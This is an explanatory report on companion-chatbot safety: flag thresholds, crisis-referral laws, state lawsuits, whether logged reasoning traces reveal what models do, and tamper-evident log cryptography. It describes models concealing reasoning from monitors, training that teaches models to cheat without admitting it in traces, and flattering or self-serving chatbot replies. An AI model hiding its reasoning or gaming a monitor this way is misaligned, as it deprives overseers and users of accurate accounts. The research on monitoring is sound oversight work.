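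Sending a parent a false alarm can do much more damage than showing a hotline number unnecessarily. A teenager who asked about a friend's self-harm, or wrote a dark poem, may have to explain it to a frightened parent. If the message concerned abuse at home or the teenager's sexuality, an alert that revealed it could put them in danger. The operator can reduce this risk by telling the parent there is concern for the child's safety without quoting the chat. Even then, some teenagers will stop confiding in a chatbot that may tell their parents. They might talk to a person instead, talk to nobody, or move to a chatbot with no safeguards.

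In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact to be notified when the user might need support. This respects the user's wishes better than calling a relative the company found in their chats. It leaves out people who never set it up, probably including many who have nobody to name.

Some plaintiffs want a much lower threshold for such alerts. In seven suits filed in California in November 2025, they ask for chatbots to alert emergency contacts immediately after a user expresses suicidal thoughts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. This rule would cover the many people who have such thoughts without being in immediate danger, and those who use a chatbot precisely because they aren't ready to tell anyone.

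Calling the police may be the only response that can stop an attack within the hour, but it is also the hardest to undo. OpenAI told CityNews that it avoids referring too many users because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns. Armed officers at the door can also make a mental health crisis more dangerous. The operator may not know the user's address, and relying on an account name or an approximate location from an internet connection could send officers to the wrong home.

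An operator can set higher thresholds for responses that would do more harm if the flag were wrong. It might show a crisis line at a score of 0.3, send the conversation to a reviewer at 0.7, and contact a parent or the police only after the reviewer agrees. The last step then depends on having reviewers on duty overnight.

### What companion-chatbot laws require

Lawmakers in the United States have mostly chosen the cheapest response, a referral. Laws in California, New York and Washington State require operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to refer them to a crisis service.

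| Law | What the protocol must do | What the operator must publish or report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and refer the user to a crisis service | Publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report the number of referrals to the state each year |
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer the user to a crisis service | No regular report |
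| Washington, HB 2225, in force from January 2027 | Detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, prevent content that encourages it, and refer the user to crisis resources | Publish the protocol and the yearly number of referrals |

These three laws demand more than paperwork, because the operator must give the user a referral. But none of them requires an operator to have a person read the flagged conversation, alert a parent or call the police. An operator could meet the referral duty with an automatic banner.

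On the facts alleged in the Raine case, SB 243 would not have required OpenAI to tell the parents anything. The law's duty to prevent self-harm content would matter more, because the family alleges that ChatGPT supplied such content. The Tumbler Ridge account falls outside the three protocols, which cover danger to the user but not threats against other people.

The laws differ in who can enforce them. In California, a person harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day. Washington treats a violation as a breach of its Consumer Protection Act, under which both individuals and the state can sue. A parent who doubts a product's protocol therefore has more direct legal recourse in California or Washington than in New York.

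In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed a much stronger duty to act in draft rules for services that imitate human personality and interaction. If a user explicitly stated an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, the draft would have required the provider to have a person take over the conversation and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Rules for these services took effect on 15 July 2026, but they may differ from the draft, so the draft doesn't establish what providers must do now.

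Under the draft's approach, a provider would act on flags as well as record them. To do this, it would need trained staff at all hours and would have to hold contact details for people who may never have used the service. A trigger that depends on an explicit statement also misses users who hint at their distress or use coded language.

### The suits by eight US states

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had brought the first such state suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states filed separately but coordinated. They share the same lawyers, and long passages of the complaints are identical, so the filings do not represent independent investigations by each state.

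The states allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves or others (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*, 2026). Their case rests on consumer protection law. They accuse OpenAI of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community (Report, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, 2026, citing Reuters). They want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. One proposed order goes far beyond the handling of flags and would stop OpenAI from developing self-improving AI models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

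OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that no system is perfect and that the company would keep improving protections such as parental controls and break reminders, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* The company also offered to work with states on what it called "realistic" AI policies.

These suits impose no new duty unless a court grants an order or OpenAI agrees to one in a settlement. Unlike the companion-chatbot laws, they test whether a company's advertising misled people, so an operator can follow a protocol exactly and still face a claim. In *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) summarise the allegation that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe when its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. On that theory, a company that advertises a governor which "reviews every reply"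 might have to answer for what parents reasonably take the phrase to mean, including whether anyone will contact them when the governor finds something.

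## What a log of an AI's thoughts contains

A log of an AI's thoughts contains text, in the form of reasoning traces or summaries, and doesn't record the computation that produced the chatbot's answer. Parents may read "the AI's thoughts are logged" too generously, as a promise that someone can look up why the chatbot gave a particular answer.

### From computation to log entry

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four kinds of material that someone overseeing a model might receive. The table applies them to an invented case in which a student asks a companion chatbot whether her essay is good.

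| Material | What an overseer would see |
|---|---|
| Internal computation | Long lists of numbers, the activations, for every token |
| Raw reasoning trace | "No thesis. She sounds anxious. Mention the thesis? Might upset her. Just praise the opening." |
| Processed trace | "Reviewed the essay and decided on encouraging feedback." |
| Explanation for the user | "I focused on your opening because it's the strongest part." |

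Someone who reads the raw trace learns that the model identified a serious fault and left it out of the reply. The summary doesn't reveal either fact. Li and colleagues warn that summaries can lose hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Their experiments covered only activations and raw traces, so they didn't measure how much a summary loses.

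A company could in principle store the activations too. Suppose a model has 60 layers that each produce 8,000 numbers per token, at two bytes a number. Storing them would take almost a megabyte per token, or almost a gigabyte for a 1,000-token reply whose text takes up a few kilobytes. Nobody could read the numbers directly, so an investigator would need probes or similar tools, and would still have to show that the tools measured the right thing.

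Summaries may also be missing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from AISI's long simulated cybersecurity tasks. AISI didn't know whether this would also happen in ordinary use. If it did, an app maker that logged summaries as "thoughts" could have large gaps in its log without having deleted anything.

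### Faithfulness and monitorability

Li and colleagues set a strict standard for faithfulness. The model's activations must encode the content of a written step, and that encoding must help to cause the output. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict or detect a behaviour from what it is allowed to read, so it depends on the monitor and the behaviour as well as the trace.

An AI's logged thoughts can be monitorable without being faithful. Suppose a chatbot nearly always writes "The user wants reassurance" before it flatters someone. If engineers delete that sentence, rerun the model from that point, and get the same flattery, the sentence apparently played no part in producing the reply. A monitor could still use it to find most of the flattering replies.

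A monitor may also misjudge a trace that reflects real computation. Li and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek look for security flaws in code. They found a pattern in its activations that went with the written step of identifying a flaw, then removed it while the model worked. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the written step corresponded to something the model used.

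A jury of three AI judges then assessed the analyses. The judges had the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer, but their overall verdict matched the human label in 42% of cases. Always answering "correct" would have matched 53%. Across three models, the jury recognised 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. It unanimously accepted one in which hidden null characters in a piece of text would supposedly make a program write past the end of its memory. This overflow can't happen because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same character. Two human reviewers agreed moderately well, which suggests that the material contained enough for a competent reader to judge the analyses.

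In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave models a hint that appealed to authority. A monitor correctly separated the answers that the hint had changed from those it hadn't, but seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor worked even though the researchers hadn't verified that the traces were faithful. However, a simple rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, which weakens the example. The paper's models had between 14 and 70 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to the largest chatbots.

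### Five conditions for a useful trace

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes five conditions that must hold before reading traces is useful for oversight, and proposes something a developer could publish for each.

| Condition | One way it fails | What a developer could publish |
|---|---|---|
| The trace exists, and the model needs it for hard reasoning | The model works out the answer internally and writes little or nothing | Terms on which qualified outsiders can examine raw traces and the model's design |
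| People can read it | The wording drifts into a private shorthand | A readability score from 0 to 4 |
| It is faithful | The model settles on an answer, then writes a plausible justification | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
| A monitor can use it to catch harm | A weak monitor accepts a bad excuse in the trace | The share of harmful cases that the monitor misses |
| It adds something to watching actions alone | The monitor does just as well without the trace | Detection rates with and without the trace |

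Davies and Bearman call this a chain because a failure early on undermines everything after it. An unreadable trace may be faithful, but a monitor still can't use it. Every failure they found in the research literature breaks at least one of the conditions, though they don't claim the list is complete.

Companion chat may often fail the first condition. Korbak and colleagues' argument for expecting useful traces, explained in the opening section, applies to long reasoning in which each step depends on earlier ones. A model probably doesn't need such reasoning to write "I missed you too, tell me about your day". If a companion encourages dependence through thousands of short, warm replies, the log may contain very little reasoning about any of them.

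The readability problem already affects working systems. OpenAI's report on misbehaving AI agents included plain-language interpretations beside extracts from the agents' traces. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that ordinary readers couldn't follow the originals. A parent who opened a log of such text would need a translation, and would have to trust whoever supplied it.

Davies and Bearman also checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish. They marked all three "partial" on the first four conditions and "full" only on the fifth. They say that at least one developer has reported every item, which is true only if partial reports count.

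### Hints, edits and paraphrases

Researchers test a trace by changing something and observing whether the answer and the trace change together, because there is no readable transcript of the computation to compare the trace with.

In a hint test, they add a clue to a question, such as "I think the answer is B", and measure how often it changes the answer. Suppose a model picks B in 20 of 100 attempts without the hint and in 70 of 100 with it. At least 50 of those 70 answers then depended on the hint. If *p*₀ is the rate without the hint and *p*₁ the rate with it, the smallest share of B answers that the hint can account for is:

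*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = (0.70 − 0.20) / 0.70 ≈ 71%

An informative trace should acknowledge the hint's influence at least that often. If *m* is the share of B answers whose traces do so, the score is:

score = min(1, *m* / *R*)

If only 14 of the 70 traces acknowledge the hint, *m* is 20% and the score is about 0.28. The test measures a whole set of answers and can't identify which ones depended on the hint, so a court couldn't use it to determine whether one entry in a log was accurate. A model that listed every detail of the prompt as an influence would also get a perfect score.

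Editing tests check whether the model uses what it has written. Researchers might change "7 × 8 = 56" to "7 × 8 = 54" in the middle of a trace and let the model continue. If the final answer changes to match, the model was relying on the written step. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the step, or it may have corrected the mistake. Deleting the whole trace shows whether the model needs one.

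In a paraphrase test, researchers reword the trace but keep its apparent meaning. A faithful explanation should work equally well in different words. If the model's performance drops, the exact wording carried information that an ordinary reader would miss. Davies and Bearman recommend publishing results from all three kinds of test because each targets a different failure.

### The case for reading traces

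Researchers used to be more pessimistic about traces. Google DeepMind's alignment team recalls in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) that a couple of years earlier, most people it heard from considered traces unfaithful. Several studies had found that hints and biases changed models' answers without appearing in the traces.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes two results from 2025 that made monitoring look more promising. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor reading traces could reliably catch leading models cheating on programming tasks. Emmons and colleagues argued that the earlier failures came from tasks the models could do without writing anything down. When a task required written reasoning, models struggled to keep the relevant part out of the trace.

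Korbak and colleagues published their position paper in July 2025, when these results were new. Its roughly forty authors came from competing companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as research groups and the UK government. The technology news site TNW (2026) reports that they asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results and limitations, and consider monitorability when deciding whether to train or release a model. They described the opportunity as new and fragile in the paper's subtitle.

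In December 2025, OpenAI developed such a set of tests, described in *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues. There are three kinds. In the first, the monitor must detect whether a change to the prompt influenced the model, as in a hint test. In the second, it must identify the steps the model took, such as which theorem it used in a proof. In the third, it must predict a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats.

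Their score rewards a monitor for catching bad cases and for leaving good ones alone. In its simplest form, it is recall multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor doesn't flag:

score = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

A monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate scores 0.76. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. For hint tests, the formula also adjusts recall for answers the model would have given without the hint.

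Guan and colleagues found that monitors worked better with access to traces than with actions alone. Their tests also identified simple models that researchers had trained to write obscure traces. The traces of two leading OpenAI models remained monitorable overall during training, though they became shorter and less informative on some tasks that the models could do with little reasoning.

Traces are especially useful for judging intent. If a model does badly on a safety test, its actions alone may not show whether it lacked the ability or failed deliberately. A chatbot might give a user the wrong opening hours for a clinic because its information was outdated, or because it was steering the user towards a paid service. The reply would be the same in both cases, but the trace might show the reason. Traces are also useful in investigations. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI says its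 trace monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 if the monitor had been running.

### Less informative traces in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that tests found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". This is the strongest recent evidence against relying on a log of thoughts, because Astra is a leading commercial model and OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

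OpenAI ran the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* with three monitors. One read only the prompt and the trace, one read the prompt and the model's actions and answers, and one read everything. Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most trace lengths with both the trace-only monitor and the monitor that read everything. Astra scored higher with the monitor that read actions and answers but not the trace.

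Most of the drop came from Astra writing less. Its traces were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared traces of the same length, much of the gap disappeared among the longer ones. A company that logged every trace from such a model could therefore still have little to read.

Length doesn't explain every result. In one test, Health Queries: Patient Opinion, OpenAI adds something to the prompt, apparently a patient's own view of the problem, and measures whether a monitor can detect its influence. The addition changed Astra's answers, but the reasons in the traces looked independent of it. Suppose a patient writes that she suspects her thyroid, and the model becomes more likely to agree. If its trace mentioned only her tiredness and weight, a reader would conclude that her symptoms had determined the answer.

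On the same test, Astra acknowledged the addition in its final answers more often than Sol did. An investigator who had only the "thoughts" could therefore miss an influence that the chatbot had mentioned to the user, so a useful log also needs to include the prompts and replies.

Astra also follows instructions about its traces much more closely. OpenAI and AISI tested this ability, which researchers call controllability, with harmless instructions such as using only lower-case letters. AISI also measured how hard a mathematics problem the model can solve without writing a trace. The result is a time horizon, which is generally how long a skilled person would need for problems that the model solves half the time.

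| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about the trace, in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed an instruction about the trace (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon in mathematics without a trace (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes means Astra can solve much harder problems without leaving any written reasoning. AISI warns that the figure may be too high if the model encountered some of the problems in training. High controllability makes the trace less trustworthy, because a model that can shape its trace on request could also do so for other reasons, though it doesn't show that the model is hiding anything. Earlier research by OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time, but the Astra figures have made that conclusion out of date.

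OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents the findings more cautiously, saying they come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. Astra succeeded in some of those tests, but OpenAI found no evidence that it could conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. The company also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. These are reasonable points about the danger of deliberate concealment, but they don't explain the drop in the standard tests, where OpenAI hadn't asked the model to hide anything.

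OpenAI doesn't know exactly why controllability rose. It is fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or penalise the content of Astra's traces directly, and quite confident that changes to the model's design didn't cause the increase. Controllability rose alongside Astra's ability to work without a trace. If later models decline in the same way, OpenAI expects to be much less confident that its present monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

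### Google's and Anthropic's reports

Google DeepMind gives a milder account of its Gemini 4 Argon model. Davies and Bearman quote the company as calling the model's monitorability "more challenging compared to past models", but its traces "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Argon's controllability was no higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's once Google accounted for trace length.

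Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. With the most effective prompt, Mythos 5.1 was slightly more controllable than the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic's audits also keep finding some unfaithful reasoning, though Davies and Bearman say the trend is improving in the more powerful models.

In these reports, all three companies describe traces as harder to use than before in at least some respect, so a maker that rents a model can't assume its log will stay as informative after an upgrade. The reports can't be used to rank the companies, because each measured its own models, and their tests and definitions differ.

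### Looped models

A model's design could also make traces less informative. A standard Transformer passes each token through its layers once. A looped model passes it through the same layers several times before writing the next token, so more of the reasoning can happen without appearing as text. Press reports have suggested that Astra has a looped design, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this, according to Davies and Bearman.

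Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested two looped Ouro models whose number of passes they could vary. They gave the models questions with a clue and checked the traces for any acknowledgment that the models had relied on it. In stress tests, they also asked the models to conceal the clue.

Under one of these stress tests, when the smaller model went from four passes to eight, its score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions, and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering questions. On the other five tasks, the trace-only scores stayed fairly stable. The looped models were not generally harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

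Ouro's two versions have only 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about leading commercial models. But they suggest that a looped design can matter for some tasks, and that a buyer shouldn't judge a log by the model's design alone.

### When a necessary trace leaves something out

Emmons and colleagues' argument implies that a model can't easily hide reasoning it has to write down. Bürger and colleagues tested whether a trace the model needs to reach its answer also contains all of its reasoning. In one task, models chose among ten thyroid conditions using details such as a patient's sex, medication and blood results. They generated up to 2,000 traces with a particular detail present and as many with it removed, then compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis. They also identified cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of being right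 without a trace.

In these cases, a patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and an entry about the thyroid medicine thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The model almost never acknowledged either influence in its traces. Using a patient's sex can be medically sensible, because thyroid disease is more common in women. But leaving it out of the trace is a failure, because a doctor reading the trace wouldn't have known that the patient's sex affected the diagnosis.

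Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model took the patient's sex into account only at the end and needed the trace for something else, such as converting blood results into familiar units. They added the detail at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and about 14% for thyroxine. The details must therefore have had most of their effect during the reasoning, perhaps by slightly influencing many steps, without showing up in the text.

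Bürger and colleagues suggest that traces become reliable when a behaviour needs many consecutive steps devoted to it. That would fit both their results and the earlier, more encouraging ones. If they are right, a log would be more likely to expose a chatbot's elaborate plan to deceive a user than a slight tendency to agree with lonely people. The experiments used harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters, partly because they needed so much computing.

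### Rewards that the trace doesn't mention

Training can also make what a model writes differ from what it does. If the reward in reinforcement learning is badly specified, training favours behaviour the designers didn't intend. For example, the developers of a companion app might want its chatbot to be supportive but reward it for keeping users online.

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) created such mismatches on purpose. In one task, they asked models to stay within a word limit but rewarded them for exceeding it. In another, they asked models to judge two equally good answers and rewarded them for choosing the one from Google's Gemini. In a third, they rewarded programs that passed some tests but failed others. For comparison, they trained the same models with correct rewards.

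The models with bad rewards did the wrong thing 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor that read the task and the trace flagged only 18% of these cases. On the word-limit task, models wrote answers up to three times too long while their traces mainly discussed how to stay within the limit. Yan and Hewitt attribute this mismatch to the reward, which shapes the models' behaviour but never appears in the prompt they reason about.

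If this also happens in companion apps, a chatbot trained to prolong conversations might write thoughtful traces about the user's wellbeing before every reply, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong in the log. Yan and Hewitt didn't test companions, and their models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters.

Yan and Hewitt found a partial remedy. They had a language model examine outputs from training and their rewards, then describe what the reward seemed to favour. When they put this description in the prompt during further training, the models began to write about the real reward. On a scale from 0 to 1, monitorability rose by an average of 0.24 or 0.42, depending on the measure.

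### Why a clean log may mean less

Davies and Bearman, citing Baker and Korbak and their colleagues, warn that if a company penalises a model for bad thoughts in the log, the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour.

For example, suppose a model earns 1 point for completing a task, and it succeeds 30% of the time when it tries honestly and 90% of the time when it cheats. The company's monitor subtracts 1 point whenever the trace mentions cheating.

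| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 |
| Cheats and doesn't write about it | 0.9 |

The penalty makes open cheating less rewarding than honest work, as the company intended. But it applies only to the written admission, so cheating without one still gets the highest reward, and training can push the model towards it. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone, because training strengthens whatever got the highest reward.

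Flags in the log can then fall much faster than harm does. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are harmful and 80 of them are flagged from their traces. After the company trains against the log, 60 in 10,000 are harmful but only 6 of those are flagged. Flags have fallen by more than 90% and harmful conversations by 40%, so a company that reported only the flags would appear to have almost solved the problem.

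To detect this, the company would have to measure harm without the traces, for example by having people label a random sample of full conversations before and after training. It could also keep the monitor's verdicts on traces out of training, so that the model isn't rewarded for a cleaner log. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, but Astra's control over its traces still increased during training.

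## What cryptographic protection of a log proves

Even an informative log is of little use in a dispute if the company that keeps it can rewrite it. Suppose a mother complains that a companion chatbot encouraged her son to skip meals. The company shows her its log entry for the conversation, which contains a kind reply and a low risk score, but she can't tell whether the company has changed it. A maker that advertises a "cryptographically protected" log seems to be addressing this doubt.

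A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the software wrote them, and completeness if it contains everything it should. Cryptography can very reliably expose a loss of integrity if someone outside the company takes part, but it is much less useful for ensuring completeness. Even a log with both properties can contain false entries, such as a reasoning trace that gives an inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer.

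### Encryption, hashes and signatures

Encryption protects users from a thief who copies the log. It doesn't prove to a parent or regulator that the log is unaltered, because whoever holds the key can change an entry and encrypt it again.

Encryption can also limit what an auditor sees. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a database. Each entry has its own key, so the operator can let an auditor read three entries out of a thousand and keep the rest private.

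A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The widely used function SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. If a regulator records the fingerprint of a transcript in March, she can recompute it in June and confirm that the company has handed over the same text. But hash functions are public and need no key, so if the only copy of the fingerprint is in the company's own files, the company can change the transcript and replace the fingerprint to match.

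To sign a text digitally, the signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed that exact text. The operator of a chatbot usually holds the private key for its own log, so it can sign an altered version as easily as the original. But anyone who receives a signed version can prove that the operator signed it. If a company sends a parent a signed transcript on Monday and shows a court a different signed transcript on Friday, the parent can prove that the company signed both.

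### A hash chain with four entries

In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint of the entry before it. Suppose a governor logs a self-harm score from 0 to 100 for each message, and calculates the fingerprints with a toy rule:

new fingerprint = last two digits of (7 × previous fingerprint + 3 × score)

The first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint. A real system would use a function such as SHA-256 and include the time and the text. The table shows the fingerprints for four messages in a complete, unaltered log, in a log that the company rewrote later, and in a log that was missing one message from the start.

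| Message | Honest log | Rewritten log | Log with an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02, score 8 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 10:03, score 92 | 44 | 04 (score changed to 12) | no entry |
| 10:05, score 15 | 53 | 73 | 13 |
| 10:09, score 20 | 31 | 71 | 51 |

The second message scored 92, and nobody at the company responded to it. If an employee later changes the score to 12 and nothing else, anyone who checks the chain will calculate 7 × 24 + 3 × 12 = 204 and expect the fingerprint 04. The log has 44, so the chain is broken. If the employee also corrects this fingerprint, the break moves to the third entry, whose fingerprint was calculated from 44.

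But the company can repair the chain by recomputing every later fingerprint, which makes each step in the rewritten log arithmetically correct. A computer could do this for a million entries in less than a minute.

Someone outside the company can detect the rewriting if they hold a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest fingerprint. If the company had sent the fingerprint 31 to an auditor at 10:10, the auditor would see that the rewritten chain ends in 71 and reject it.

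In the log with an omission, the software never wrote an entry for the second message, so the chain goes from the first message to the third and ends in 51. If the company sends 51 to the auditor, the log will keep matching the checkpoint, because nobody has changed an entry. Numbering the entries wouldn't reveal the omission, since the software could give the third message the number 2.

Much of the later work on protected logs builds on *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, by Schneier and Kelsey (1999). They wanted to protect a log on a machine that an intruder might take over. The machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces that key with its hash and destroys the original:

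next key = hash(current key)

Nobody can feasibly run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but can't recover the earlier keys. He can delete old entries but can't forge replacements, and a separate trusted machine that holds the first key will detect the deletion when it next checks the log.

In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, an earlier version of the paper, Schneier and Kelsey explain that no method can protect entries written after an intruder takes control, because the machine will then write whatever the intruder wants. Kelsey repeated the warning in a mailing-list post, writing that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written" (quoted in Travis H., 2006, *Interesting bit of a quote*). A company that runs its own chatbot controls the logging machine from the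 first entry, and could also keep the old keys instead of destroying them.

### Merkle trees and outside checkpoints

Checking a long hash chain is slow because the auditor has to go through every entry between two checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, reduced the work with a Merkle tree. The software hashes the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint, the root, covers the whole log. To prove that one entry belongs to the log, the operator supplies only the neighbouring fingerprints along the path from that entry to the root. For 80 million entries, the path has about 27 steps. A proof from their prototype was 3 KB, while a hash chain might need 800 MB.

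Crosby and Wallach assume that an untrusted operator writes and signs the entire log. Auditors can demand two kinds of proof. A membership proof shows that a particular entry is still in the log, and an incremental proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's. They write that "Tamper-evidence requires auditing," and their design needs at least one incorruptible auditor. Auditors must also compare the root hashes they have received, because otherwise the operator could keep two logs and show one to a parent and the other to a regulator.

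A chat app could use this design to give users a receipt for every reply. A user who kept her receipts could then show that the company had dropped one of her conversations from the log. The receipts would not cover events she never sees, such as the governor's score for her message.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how well each layer of protection exposes tampering. They changed, deleted and swapped entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions. They also forked the log into two versions that share a beginning and then diverge.

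| Tampering | Hash chain | With a Merkle tree | With outside checkpoints as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry changed | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Entry deleted | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Entries swapped | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Log forked | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contains its hash. A company could therefore cut any number of entries off the end of a plain hash chain, and the rest would still verify. The Merkle tree avoided this problem only because the verifier had the tree's original fingerprints. An operator that could also replace those fingerprints could recompute the tree, just as it could recompute the chain.

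The outside party can be an auditor, a timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a blockchain in their own system and prefer it because the two sides of a dispute don't have to agree in advance on whom to trust. They accept that a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper when both sides already trust it. They estimate that a checkpoint after every 100 events would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain network. At one event per second, an operator would then have up to 100 seconds to rewrite an entry before the next checkpoint fixed it.

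Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave reasoning traces out of their recorder, which stores only the action that the model proposed. They explain that traces vary between models and raise privacy concerns, and that a model's provider may forbid customers to log them. A maker could therefore use this strong form of protection and have no "thoughts" in its log.

### Attested hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

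Attested hardware can provide evidence of which program writes the log. The processor contains a secret key from its manufacturer and uses it to sign a fingerprint of the program it is running. An outsider can then check whether that program matches a published version. If every reply had to pass through a logging program checked this way, the operator couldn't secretly replace it with one that skipped entries.

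Bindschaedler and colleagues think this would make omissions much harder, although their system doesn't include it yet. The outsider would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, read the published program, and be sure that replies had no other route to the user. Crosby and Wallach say that such hardware must withstand an attacker with complete physical access, which a company has if it runs the chatbot on its own machines.

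A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. For example, a company could publish a checkpoint and prove that every entry with a score above 90 also contains a reviewer's decision, without showing anyone the conversations. Bindschaedler and colleagues list a similar use as future work. Anyone with the checkpoint could verify the proof, but it would cover only what is in the log, so it would still be valid if the company had invented the reviewers' decisions.

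### "Not by you, not by the AI"

FairWitnessAI sells software that records a user's conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. On its website, it advertises the record with the words "Nothing alterable. Not by you, not by the AI." It made a similar promise on an earlier version of the site, where it described the logs as signed and hash-chained.

A chatbot that only produces text can't open the log file, so the promise about the AI is easy to accept. The promise about the user is more doubtful. According to the vendor's product page for Professional Record, all processing is local and the encryption key never leaves the user's device, so the user's computer holds the conversations, the chain and the key. In principle, a skilled user could change a record and recompute everything after it, as in the rewritten log above.

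A plain hash chain still passes verification if only its newest records are deleted, although the page also says that verification will fail if any record is deleted.

An outside checkpoint would expose both kinds of tampering. The vendor doesn't mention one on the product page and advertises "Nothing Transmitted", which seems to rule out sending a fingerprint anywhere. The page does list "cryptographic timestamps", which could serve as checkpoints if they come from an outside service, and the software may have other protections that the vendor doesn't describe. A buyer could find out by asking who outside the computer holds the latest fingerprint and who has the key to sign a replacement.

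Neither version of the promise mentions the operator of the log. With the local product, the operator is effectively the user. In the enterprise version, the software can run as a proxy between employees and the AI, so the employer controls the machine that keeps the record. If an employee disputes what the AI told her, her employer may have a motive and the means to change the record. A companion app that used the vendor's wording would leave the same gap, because "you" would mean the parent, "the AI" would mean the chatbot, and neither term would cover the company that runs the database.

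Hard Witness is a product for regulators and AI safety institutes. Its maker says that several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint, so the company that deploys the AI can't edit the log afterwards. If this works as advertised, it protects well against later edits. But the events still come from software that the company runs, and the witnesses can't sign an event they never receive.

### Two histories, one log

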